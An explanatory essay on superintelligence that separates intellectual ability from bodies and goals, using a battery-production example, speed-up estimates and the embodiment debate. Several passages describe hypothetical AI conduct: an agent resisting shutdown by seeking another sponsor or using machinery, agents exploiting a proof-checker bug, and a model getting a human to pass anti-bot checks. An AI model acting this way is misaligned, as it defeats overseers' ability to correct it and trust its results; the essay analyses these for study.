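# Superintelligence with and without a body: abilities, goals and competition for resources

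## Two meanings of superintelligence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellectual ability far above any human's. Most definitions go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) applied the word to an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. A chess program that beats every grandmaster therefore does not qualify, because it only plays chess. Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual could, but they are not intellects, and they do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a real-time conversation.

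Bostrom's definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. The definition also doesn't mention a body or goals. The paper mentions robot limbs, along with cameras and microphones, only as a way to give a brain-like network something to learn from.

A more recent definition sets the bar higher but has the same gap. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system should also finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition covers "virtually all tasks and domains of human activity", which, read literally, would include plumbing and nursing. But the report excludes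 forecasts about robotics and defines the human-level system below superintelligence by its results on "cognitive" tasks, so its definition of superintelligence describes intellectual performance.

The formal measure from which they take inspiration, the Legg-Hutter score, makes the gap easier to see. It adds up how well a system does in every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

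The sum runs over all the tasks. V is the reward that the system can expect to collect in a given task. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. The reward is part of the task, so whoever sets the task decides what success is, and the score measures how much of it the system achieves. The sum does not depend on what the system would do without a task. The formula assumes that the system can act, but printing a sentence counts as an action.

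In this first sense, a superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human performance across virtually all intellectual tasks, whether or not it has a body or goals of its own. In the second sense, more common in films and in much public argument, it is a being that looks around, moves things and has plans. The two senses are easy to confuse, which matters because most of the frightening conclusions, and some of the hopeful ones, depend on the body and goals that the second sense adds.

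### Agents, goals and bodies

An agent is a system that chooses actions over time because of their expected effect on some outcome. Philosophers have stricter and looser definitions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) cites Christian List's, which requires states that represent how things are, states that represent how the agent would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. A firm or a court can be an agent by that standard. Other accounts in Fourie's survey treat agency as a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, profile AI systems by their autonomy, efficacy, generality and goal complexity. This approach seems to suit machines better, since a program that compares fares, books a trip and finds another route when the airline cancels a flight is more of an agent than a thermostat, which barely qualifies.

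A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom gives the example of people who file their tax returns without any passion for it, because failing to file would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. He argues that an artificial mind could have only one final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He takes intelligence to be skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and such skill can serve almost any end. This is the core of his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

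A system can have a goal without having goals of its own. The travel program pursues the trip because somebody asked for it, and drops the trip when that person changes plans. A system has its own goals when it pursues certain outcomes across situations without being asked each time, and would continue even if its users wanted otherwise. Intelligence does not seem to require this. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively, and that people mistake the human ability to invent new goals for part of intelligence. The paper does list motivation as a requirement, but only in the sense of knowing a present state and a desired one, and an instruction can supply that.

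A body here means sensors and moving parts that a system directly controls and uses to continually perceive and act on the physical world. The engineering paper *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction between disembodied agents, which work through digital signals alone, and embodied agents, which need a physical carrier such as an industrial arm or an unmanned vehicle. The paper doesn't count agents with simulated bodies as embodied, though other authors do, and philosophers have larger disagreements about what a body is.

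Every AI system is physical in the sense that it runs on hardware. Its physical base is the chips, power plants, mines, factories and repair work that keep it running, whoever operates them. A chatbot has a large physical base but no body, and it does not control the power station that supplies its electricity.

### Four combinations

Bodies and goals can vary separately, which gives four kinds of system. Any of them could in principle be superhuman at intellectual work.

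| | No goals of its own | Goals of its own |
|---|---|---|
| **No body** | A question-answering system, which replies and then waits | A software agent with aims of its own, which works towards them over networks |
| **Body** | A factory robot following orders | An embodied agent with aims of its own, which moves through the world and uses its own hands |

The factory robot is the most familiar machine here. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, counted a record 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. Most are bolted in place and repeat one task. A superhuman robot in the same job would see what it was doing and understand spoken instructions, but it would still be carrying out somebody else's wishes. The only clear examples so far of embodied agents with their own goals are people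 and other animals.

The table's categories are less distinct in practice. Writers on AI call a system that only answers questions an oracle. Even this apparently clearest case of ability without goals is a kind of agent if it keeps answering questions in a persistent world, as Genewein and colleagues point out, because the text it produces acts on that world. If its only goal is to predict the future accurately, it has an incentive to make the future more predictable or to nudge its users towards easier questions. The rows can also overlap. OpenAI did not design its language model Astra for physical work, but with a robotic arm and a video feed it can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, according to *Humanoid robots are coming*, a report carried by the Hindustan Times.

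Public arguments about superintelligence often start with a system that answers questions and end with an embodied agent that has its own goals. For example, they may move quickly from a model proving a famous theorem to machines competing with people for the planet. There may be a sound argument connecting the two, but it has several steps, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the others.

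An argument that moves from a system's performance to its goals has to explain where the goals would come from. Genewein and colleagues provide part of the explanation by arguing that human oversight is slow and costly, which gives developers strong reasons to build systems that work without it. That explains only autonomy. A system that works unsupervised for a week on a user's task is still doing what the user asked, and something more would have to happen before it carried on against the user's wishes. Moving from software to a body is largely an engineering problem. Robots have to exist in useful numbers and work reliably, and the system has to be the one controlling them. Even then, it would compete for energy and matter only if its goals required a lot of both.

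The leap probably comes easily because evolution gave both a body and a set of wants to every highly intelligent creature that anyone has met. Bostrom warns against assuming the same of machines. An alien that cared about food, injury or its offspring would not be very surprising, because it would have evolved too, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these things at all.

The opposite mistake is to infer that an AI without a body isn't dangerous. The Economist observes in *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* that people who fear what AI might do have taken comfort from the clumsiness of robots. This also overlooks a software agent with its own goals, which could get a good deal done by having people act for it.

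In December 2026, AI is far better at intellectual work than at physical work. Language models have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, but robots "still struggle to fold a bedsheet", according to The Economist. AI acts on the world mostly through software, and Steve Newman finds in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) that physical AI is mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos.

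### One goal in four systems

A single example helps to keep the four combinations apart. Suppose that a superhuman system is concerned with doubling the world's battery production.

The goal is ordinary, and people are already achieving it without superhuman help. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026), worldwide deployment of lithium-ion batteries in 2025 was six times that of 2020, a doubling about every two years. The goal is also complete once production has doubled, unlike a goal such as making as many batteries as possible, which would never be complete.

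Doubling the world's battery output would be hard, even though existing factories have enough rated capacity to do it. Electric vehicles took 1.2 terawatt-hours of batteries in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), a little over 70% of the total, so the world installed about 1.6 or 1.7 terawatt-hours in all. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* puts the rated capacity of the world's battery factories at more than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But most plants can take more than five years from opening to get near their rated output, and new producers often throw away much of what they make. Factories also need materials and customers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo supplies almost two-thirds of the world's cobalt, and the price doubled after its government banned exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. A clever plan can solve only some of these problems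 of chemistry, construction, markets and governments.

If a battery manufacturer asks the question-answering system how to double production, the system returns a better plan than any team of consultants could write. The plan includes a cathode that needs no cobalt, a fix for the defects that spoil cells in new plants, and a list of idle production lines worth restarting. The system then does nothing until someone asks another question, so no lithium is mined unless people decide to mine it.

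The software agent with aims of its own acts without being asked a question. Its final goal is to double production, and it pursues that goal through anything it can reach over a network. It designs cells, writes to suppliers, trades in lithium to raise money and lobbies the ministry that sets the export quota. Other people and their machines still do all the physical work. If the company running the system decided that the world had enough batteries, the software agent would have a reason to find another sponsor or change the company's mind, while the question-answering system would have no stake in the matter.

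If the system has a body but no goals of its own, it is a superhuman version of a factory robot. It drives the mining trucks, moves the arms on the production line and checks every battery cell through its own cameras. It doubles production or closes half the lines when its owners order it to. Such a system could still do great harm if the owners gave bad orders or worded good ones carelessly, but it would not resist shutdown to keep making batteries.

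A system with both a body and aims of its own has the same trucks and arms, but it now pursues the doubling for itself. An order to close the lines is an obstacle, and the system can use heavy machinery to get around it. People usually have this version in mind when they worry about a superintelligence that takes what it needs. Even here, though, the system may run on chips from a factory that people operate and power from a grid that people repair. Its body gives it direct control of some trucks and arms, but whether it could manage without people depends on its physical base.

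## What superhuman performance without a body can and cannot do

"Superhuman" has a definite meaning only relative to a specific task, specific human competitors, and the time and tools they get. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division. Calling a system superhuman in general requires a way to combine its results on very different tasks. The best-known attempt is the Legg-Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

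The score multiplies a system's expected reward in each task by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the task's shortest description, so simple tasks count for much more. A task with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a task with a 20-bit description about one in a million. No task offers a total reward above 1, so perfect play in the 10-bit task adds as much to the score as perfect play in 1,024 of the 20-bit tasks.

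These weights are disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification, though it supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, think the weights follow from first principles, but they grant that an average over all computable worlds may not be what matters for a machine in this one. The formula is also hard to turn into a test because, as Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, more computation can bring an estimate closer to the true score but never determine it exactly.

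The formula's most important omission for a system without a body is probably time. The system and its environment take turns, and the score depends on turns rather than seconds, so a single turn could be a chess move or a two-year drug trial. The formula also leaves out the electricity and computer chips the system uses.

Genewein and colleagues take the idea of a continuous scale from the score and place two rough marks on it. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be far above human level on many of those tasks, because current models already are, though they lack breadth. The second mark is superintelligence, a system that would win the ten-year contest against tens of thousands of experts. With 30,000 experts, the machine would have about one year to do better than 300,000 years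 of human work.

The test limits the experts to the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a cut-off date, the experts could win any contest by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which a system is superintelligent once help from a large group of humans no longer improves its results. They preferred the first test, partly because people would still have to decide which results were worth having.

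### Results from 2026

The achievements of 2026 are superhuman only in particular kinds of work, so they aren't superintelligence by this definition. But they give a good idea of how far a system can get without a body.

Mathematics is the clearest case. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. An average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI claims results that include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about the limits of approximate computation, and a solution to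 the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s.

People supplied the questions, chose which results were significant enough to publish, and edited at least one paper for readability. Data centres supplied the computing. Nobody had to measure anything, because a complete proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, and a program called Lean can do much of the checking. OpenAI warns that some of the proofs not checked with Lean may contain errors.

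Cryptography is similar, as long as the evidence already exists. In 2000 the US standards institute NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves that now protect much of the internet's traffic. Each curve came with a seed, a number that fixes part of its equation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. People worried about a back door. The best available explanation was that an NSA employee had made the seeds by scrambling a joke about a pay rise.

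An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model, without hints, where the seeds came from and got an answer in under half an hour. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that the model dropped the joke story, guessed that the original program had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s, and checked 34 possible combinations against the published numbers. Several seeds had a pattern of zeros typical of a generator called lrand48, and this pattern had about a 1 in 5,810 probability of arising by chance. The model then ran the generator backwards and recovered ten starting values, all of them clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

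The physical step in this case took place nearly thirty years ago, when somebody ran a program on a computer with a clock. The evidence had been in a public document ever since, but nobody had been able to interpret it. Anthropic's team still could not explain the seed of another curve, B-163, or the origin of some other constants in the standard. If the published numbers don't contain enough information to settle those questions, more thinking won't help, and someone would have to find an old disk or a retired programmer.

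In July, the model Claude Mythos found two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms, which needed computers but no laboratory. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) describes one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and another on a shortened version of the encryption standard AES. Mythos had already found mistakes in how programmers implement such algorithms, but according to Anthropic, the new flaws were in the mathematics of the algorithms themselves.

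AI research is closer to ordinary experimental science, because researchers often have to try a new training method to find out whether it works. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave eight research problems to 20 models and recruited 24 human experts, with at least two experts on each problem. The problems included choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. The models and experts could only propose experiments and interpret the results. For every participant, the same coding agent wrote the programs and ran them on a single Nvidia H100 chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time.

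Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best expert on each problem, so it would need about 17 hours to get as far as the expert got in 40. The uncertainty is large because there were only eight problems, and the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much. Recent models seem to be improving much faster in speed than in the quality of their final results. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, regardless of chip time, have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no acceleration.

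Here people supplied the problems, and an existing chip carried out every physical step. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback, so the result is a poor guide to fields where an experiment takes a season.

Choosing what to work on is a different skill, and models look weaker at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Chance would give 50%, and the estimate for another human researcher was 77%. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the papers that human researchers went on to publish. The agents fell well short, more because they failed to turn promising directions into the concrete approaches researchers pursued than because they missed those directions. But both tests use human choices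 as the standard, so a model with unusual but better ideas would do badly on them.

### Checking new ideas against the world

All these problems were stated in concepts that people had already worked out. Current models also learn mostly from human text, which already describes the world in concepts such as "force" and "cause". They may therefore be superb at combining such concepts but unable to form new ones from raw observations, a possible limit that Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, holds the stronger view that computation can't discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols to reality.

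Their main illustration is a thought experiment in which a modern model has the same quantity of training text, but all the science in it dates from before Newton. They find it highly improbable that the model, without calculus or any idea of universal gravitation, could reason its way to general relativity.

That seems right, but it may not show much about machines. People in 1650 could not have reasoned their way to general relativity either. Their successors needed more than two centuries, better telescopes and many measurements that nobody in 1650 could have made. The example may only show that theories need data. It would be stronger evidence that models can't form concepts if a model had both the old data and the new measurements and still failed to see what a human physicist saw.

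Even a system that invents concepts easily would face what Genewein and colleagues call the embodied bottleneck. A new concept helps predict the world only if it holds up when tested against the world, and the test takes as long as the physical process involved. They mention the rates of chemical reactions, the speed of moving heavy objects, and systems such as organisms and the weather, which nobody can simulate precisely for long.

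Someone buying a battery with the cobalt-free cathode that the question-answering system proposed will want to know whether it still works after a thousand charges. If each charge and each discharge takes an hour, the test lasts 83 days. Engineers can speed up ageing by heating the cell, but then someone has to show that hot cells age in the same way as cool ones, which takes another slow test. Construction and medicine have longer delays. A new factory has to be built before anyone can measure how much of its output is defective, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years.

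The word "embodied" is slightly misleading here, because the system needs contact with the world but not a body of its own. A technician can provide that contact by building the cell and typing in the readings. A body or a robotic laboratory can save the time spent waiting for people to do this work, but it would not remove the rest of the delay, since the battery would still take just as long to charge.

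### How much faster a project becomes

The size of the bottleneck depends on how much of a project's time is spent on physical work. Suppose that developing the cathode takes 100 weeks: 60 of thinking (reading, designing and analysing) and 40 of making and testing cells. A system that thinks a thousand times faster cuts the 60 weeks to about ten hours. Making and testing cells still takes 40 weeks, so the whole project is only about 2.5 times faster.

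The general rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the time that goes on thinking and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. With p at 0.6, the speed-up can never exceed 2.5, even if thought is instantaneous. Thinking that is merely ten times faster already gives 2.2, so nearly all the benefit comes early. In pure mathematics, where p is close to 1, a thousandfold gain in thinking would come through almost whole.

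This calculation covers a single project, but a fast thinker could supply ideas to many projects at once. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They add that an AI company could start that many extra artificial researchers within hours by giving them priority over other work. However, these researchers would all still need experiments, and they would soon be waiting to use the same laboratory.

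The 40 weeks are not fixed either, because nobody has to perform a test that a computer can simulate well enough. The game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing simulated games against itself, which was possible because the rules of chess describe the game completely. Batteries are harder to simulate. Physicists know the basic equations, but no computer can come close to solving them exactly for a whole cell that ages over years, so engineers use approximations and compare them with real cells. Simulation is therefore least reliable for really new materials, which are furthest from what people have already measured.

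A powerful optimiser can also exploit errors in a simulated check. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some of the agents protested and tried to alert the organisers. A search for battery designs could likewise find a material that performs well in a simulator because of a mistake in its model. Testing a real cell would expose the mistake, but the test would take time.

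Choosing better experiments would also save time, and *TasteVal* gives a rough idea of how much. If the system were 2.3 times as efficient at the bench as the experts, the 40 weeks would shrink to about 17 and the whole project would be 5.7 times faster. At the ends of the 95% interval, the project would be 2.9 or 10.9 times faster. These estimates are imprecise because they extrapolate from training language models to testing battery cells, which is a considerable leap.

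Automated laboratories can speed up the handling. AI research almost has one already, since the coding agent in *TasteVal* could start the next experiment at any hour without a person there. A chemistry laboratory needs robots to do the same. Suppose that half of the 40 weeks is spent mixing, assembling and moving samples, by staff who work 40 hours a week, and the other half is spent on tests that run unattended. Robots that work at the same pace for all 168 hours of the week would cut the handling from 20 weeks to just under five, but the tests would still take 20 weeks.

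| Change to the project | Thinking (weeks) | Making and testing (weeks) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 1 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 6 | 40 | 2.2 |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 0.06 | 40 | 2.5 |
| The same, with robots handling samples day and night | 0.06 | 24.8 | 4.0 |
| The same, with simulation replacing half the tests instead | 0.06 | 20 | 5.0 |
| The same, with experiments chosen 2.3 times as efficiently instead | 0.06 | 17.4 | 5.7 |
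| Thinking 1,000 times faster and all three savings together | 0.06 | 5.4 | 18 |

The last row overstates the speed-up because it multiplies savings that overlap. A simulation that rules out bad designs is already a way of choosing experiments. Even with that overstatement, the project takes more than five weeks, nearly all of it at the bench. An eighteenfold speed-up would still transform an industry. A field would do ten years of work in under seven months, although the thinking alone could go much faster.

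Buying more robots would help less than one might expect. Jaffe and Sherburn make a similar point about chips, that a bigger cluster allows more experiments in each round, but learning from the results over more rounds takes a longer run. Testing a thousand battery cells at once can show which of a thousand recipes is best. But if the next recipe depends on how this batch ages, even a superintelligence has to wait for the results.

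## What counts as a body, and whether intelligence needs one

A system that designs a new battery cathode doesn't need hands of its own, though somebody has to build and test the cells. Some roboticists and psychologists would object that a system that has never handled anything could not understand the world well enough to outthink people about it. If they are right, a superintelligence without a body would be impossible, not just slow.

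Researchers also disagree about what a body is. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, found six notions of embodiment in cognitive science. The loosest requires only that a system and its surroundings can disturb each other. A granite outcrop in Antarctica qualifies, because the rock and the wind disturb each other. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, complained that nobody seemed able to define the term without letting in trivial cases.

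Four meanings of "having a body" matter most for AI. The weakest is running on physical hardware, which every program does. A program can also have a simulated body, which it uses to sense and act in a simulated world. It can have a robot's body in the ordinary sense, controlling a real machine through sensors and motors. The fourth meaning is having a living body, which dies without food, warmth and repair.

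Some of the disagreement about whether intelligence needs a body comes from mixing up these meanings of "body". Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that general intelligence requires embodiment, but they count simulated systems as embodied. Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that intelligence does not require embodiment, which they define as presence in the physical world. An intelligent dog that existed only in a video game would therefore be consistent with both positions.

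### Four hard cases

| | Physical hardware | Simulated body | Control of real machines | Living body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A data centre running a language model** | Yes | No | Only if the model runs the cooling or other equipment | No |
| **A language model directing people through earpieces** | Yes | No | No, because the people can refuse | No, although its helpers have them |
| **A swarm of drones run by one program** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
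| **A character in a physics simulation** | Yes | Yes | No | Only within the simulation |

A data centre has thermometers, fans and pumps, but a language model running on its chips normally has no access to them. If the operator let the model run the cooling, it would have a very limited body that could sense heat and move air but not replace a broken pump. The hardware alone seems to contribute nothing to the model's intelligence. Ma and Narayanan point out that the same computation gives the same result on a different computer, so the machine's physical form doesn't shape the thinking.

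It is harder to say whether workers with earpieces count as an agent's body. Suppose the software agent meant to double battery production gives every worker in a battery-cell plant a camera and an earpiece. It sees what they see and tells them which valve to turn. For routine work this is nearly as good as having several hundred pairs of hands. But each instruction passes through a person who can misunderstand it, refuse it or call the police, so the agent doesn't have direct control. The workers also supply the physical skill, so the agent can ask for a tighter seal without knowing how a tight seal feels.

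A group of drones controlled by one program is a single body, even though the drones aren't joined together, because the program receives all their signals and steers them all. The program keeps running if a few drones crash. If each drone made its own decisions and negotiated with the rest, there would be many embodied systems instead of one.

A simulated character might get tired, fall over and starve, but its actions don't move anything outside the computer. It may still learn a lot from its simulated body. The argument that intelligence needs a body is about what a system learns from having one, rather than what the body lets it do.

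### The argument that intelligence needs a body

Three writers have done much to shape this argument: Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist. None of them states it in exactly this form, but their claims fit together as follows:

1. A generally intelligent system has symbols or concepts that mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who read its output.
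2. Symbols cannot get all their meaning from other symbols. Some of them must connect directly to things in the world.
3. A system makes that connection by sensing things, acting on them and finding out when it was wrong.
4. Only a system with a body can do this.
5. So general intelligence, and anything beyond it, needs a body.

The second premise is the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a computer's symbols could have meaning of their own when everything they mean seems to come from "the meanings in our heads". He gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more definitions, so the learner never connects a word to the thing it refers to, such as a horse. The problem resembles John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a program that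 handles Chinese without understanding it. An important difference, according to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), is that Harnad was hopeful of a solution.

Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, proposes a robot as the solution to the problem of grounding words. He explains that people ground a word such as "mushroom" by trial and error. They interact with mushrooms and other objects, get corrected, and learn which features tell them apart. Once people have grounded enough words this way, they can learn the rest from definitions. Research on dictionaries suggests that about 1,000 words, many of them learned early in childhood, could be enough to define all the others.

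In Harnad's view, language models have not grounded even one word. They pass conversational tests by "cheating", using a vast supply of text from people who did the grounding. He allows that a language model can teach a learner who already has the basic words, because only the learner has to understand the definitions. A robot would therefore need to learn only its first thousand words by interacting with the things they name, and could get the rest of its education from books. Harnad still wants the robot to match humans in physical ability as well as conversation, but he doesn't require it to be alive.

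Brooks (1990) reached a similar position by building robots. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he rejected the usual method of the time, in which a robot built a symbolic description of its surroundings and then reasoned about it. He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot should look at it often instead of consulting a description.

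His robot Allen had no description of its surroundings. Its lowest control layer treated each sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, with nearer obstacles pushing harder. A second layer made it wander in a new direction about every ten seconds, and a third sent it towards distant places. Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody came near, then scurried away. Two smaller robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars whose entire program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. They chased moving objects and stopped just short of hitting them, although no part of the program described such a chase.

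Brooks also appealed to evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. If that whole period were compressed into one year, people would have been writing for about 45 seconds. He inferred that language and expert reasoning are "rather simple" once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive, because those abilities took nearly all of that time to evolve.

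This is good evidence that movement and perception are hard, but weaker evidence that reasoning depends on them. Evolution couldn't start with abstract reasoning because every ancestor had to survive, but engineers can. Brooks rejected starting with symbols because symbolic robots performed worse than his own, but that comparison was about getting around a room. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as alternative environments, where an agent could act on something real at much lower cost.

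### Mitchell on "pure intelligence"

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) calls it a fallacy to suppose that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites evidence that the brain structures behind thinking are extensively linked to those for sensing and movement, and that many abstract concepts have a bodily basis, as when people speak of grasping an idea. She also thinks that emotions and social biases, which many people regard as obstacles to reason, help make human intelligence possible.

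Mitchell therefore objects to two imagined superintelligences: Bostrom's machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by eliminating people. She argues that both have superhuman intelligence without basic common sense, yet keep a computer's speed, precision and programmability. She says nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports this combination, and that these speculations rest on "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence".

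She rejects one account of the danger from advanced AI but does not claim that such AI would be safe. She lists as an open question how far emotions, goals and embodiment can be separated from the rest of cognition.

Even so, the argument has two weaknesses. First, the evidence from psychology and neuroscience comes from humans and other animals, which have all these attributes together, so it can't show that the attributes must occur together. Second, "common sense" could mean only knowing what people would object to, or also caring about it. Russell's climate system might know that people would object to being eliminated, but it doesn't care, and learning more about the world wouldn't necessarily make it care.

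Mitchell lists desires and "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy" among the things that human intelligence seems to combine. If she is right, a superintelligence built on that pattern would be an agent with desires and a strong sense of self, which many people would find at least as alarming as a paperclip machine.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence needs grounding but deny that grounding needs a body, so they dispute the fourth premise. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They chose these by reviewing five established definitions, including Legg and Hutter's, and arguing that an agent with all four properties would satisfy each definition.

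They argue that prediction doesn't need grounding, because language models predict text extremely well from statistics alone. Motivation does need it, because a pure predictor has no basis for ranking one state above another until something outside the symbols gives the states a value. Understanding causes requires an environment with consistent rules, where the agent can act and see what changes. Learning from experience requires the same environment and a way to tell better results from worse. A chess program has all of this without a body, and so does a program that writes and runs code. They see staying alive as just a long and difficult goal in a complicated environment.

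It doesn't quite follow that one bodiless agent could have all four properties at once, so Ma and Narayanan use a thought experiment to show how it could. They imagine a language model that browses the internet, keeps files as its memory and writes its own tools. A cooperative human asks it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. The model looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code or processing data, compares the returns and does more of whatever pays best. The human follows instructions to transfer money, verify an identity and get past the checks that keep bots off websites, but contributes no ideas.

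The human seems to serve as a borrowed body for the model. This probably isn't a problem for a theory of intelligence, because the model does all the planning, and a paralysed physicist is no less intelligent for needing an assistant. It matters more for power, because the model gets the money only if someone with hands and a bank account cooperates, just as the agent with the earpieces needs willing workers.

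Ma and Narayanan also answer the objection that digital worlds carry too little information. They cite the sampling theorem, under which a recording can preserve a continuous signal perfectly if it samples at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. For sounds up to 20,000 cycles a second, that means just over 40,000 samples a second. Human senses have limited resolution too, and a system can combine text with pictures and sound. But the theorem applies only to signals that somebody has recorded, and a welder's feel for when a joint is about to fail may never have been recorded.

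They answer the objection that only a body can teach physical intuition by saying that an agent in a digital world can be intelligent without that intuition. They add that software can learn about gravity from video, but grant that a body may be the only practical way to gain full physical intuition. They also expected AI to arise first in embodied systems. So far the opposite has happened, since the systems that proved famous theorems in 2026 learned mostly from text.

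Ma and Narayanan leave open whether text alone can ground a word. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that it can. On their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through many intermediate steps, and if training or evolution kept the state because the information was useful. Text carries information about uranium because people who measured uranium wrote about it. Training a model to give accurate answers favours internal states that track the facts.

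On this account a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. Connecting a language model to a robot that only receives its commands adds no meaning to the model's words. Newer robot models are different because their training links what they see to what they do and whether it worked. Harnad would still say that the text-trained model relies on other people's grounding. That dispute may never end, but it has little bearing on how useful or dangerous a superintelligence would be. For example, if a superintelligence designed a battery with a cobalt-free cathode, the battery would hold its charge whether or not the system's word "cobalt" had a meaning of its own.

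### What survives the results of 2026

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the view that artificial general intelligence is impossible, and argues that recent audits have undermined the benchmark scores that seem to show progress towards it. This objection has little force against a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A model can do well on a benchmark because it has seen the answers, but there was no earlier proof for it to have seen. Mathematics is only part of general intelligence, so the proof doesn't refute the impossibility claim.

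*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) lists embodiment among the essential ingredients of humanity's greatest achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. Famous theorems surely belong among those achievements, and systems without bodies have now proved several. One possible reply is Fellous and colleagues' suggestion that language models may show only "simulated" general intelligence, while the "actual" kind may need a body. But if both kinds produce the same proofs and plans, the distinction makes no difference to what the system can do.

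Bakshi (2026) makes the best current case for the body in *What General Intelligence Requires*. He defends the moderate position that a body provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot, but says the evidence doesn't show that a disembodied system can never be generally intelligent. He describes 23 constraints on general intelligence, including grounding, causal reasoning and embodiment, and argues that they are "non-reducible", meaning that solving one does not solve another. For example, a system could connect every word to its object and still not know what causes what, or reason perfectly about causes and still lack whatever a body contributes.

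He is not very impressed by robots that run on language models, because he thinks they learn concepts in the wrong order. A child handles cups before learning the word "cup", whereas such a robot starts with the word and gets some practice with cups later. But it isn't obvious that the order matters. OpenAI's Astra, which began as a language model, could teach itself to paint with a robotic arm, which would be surprising if concepts from text were useless for controlling a body.

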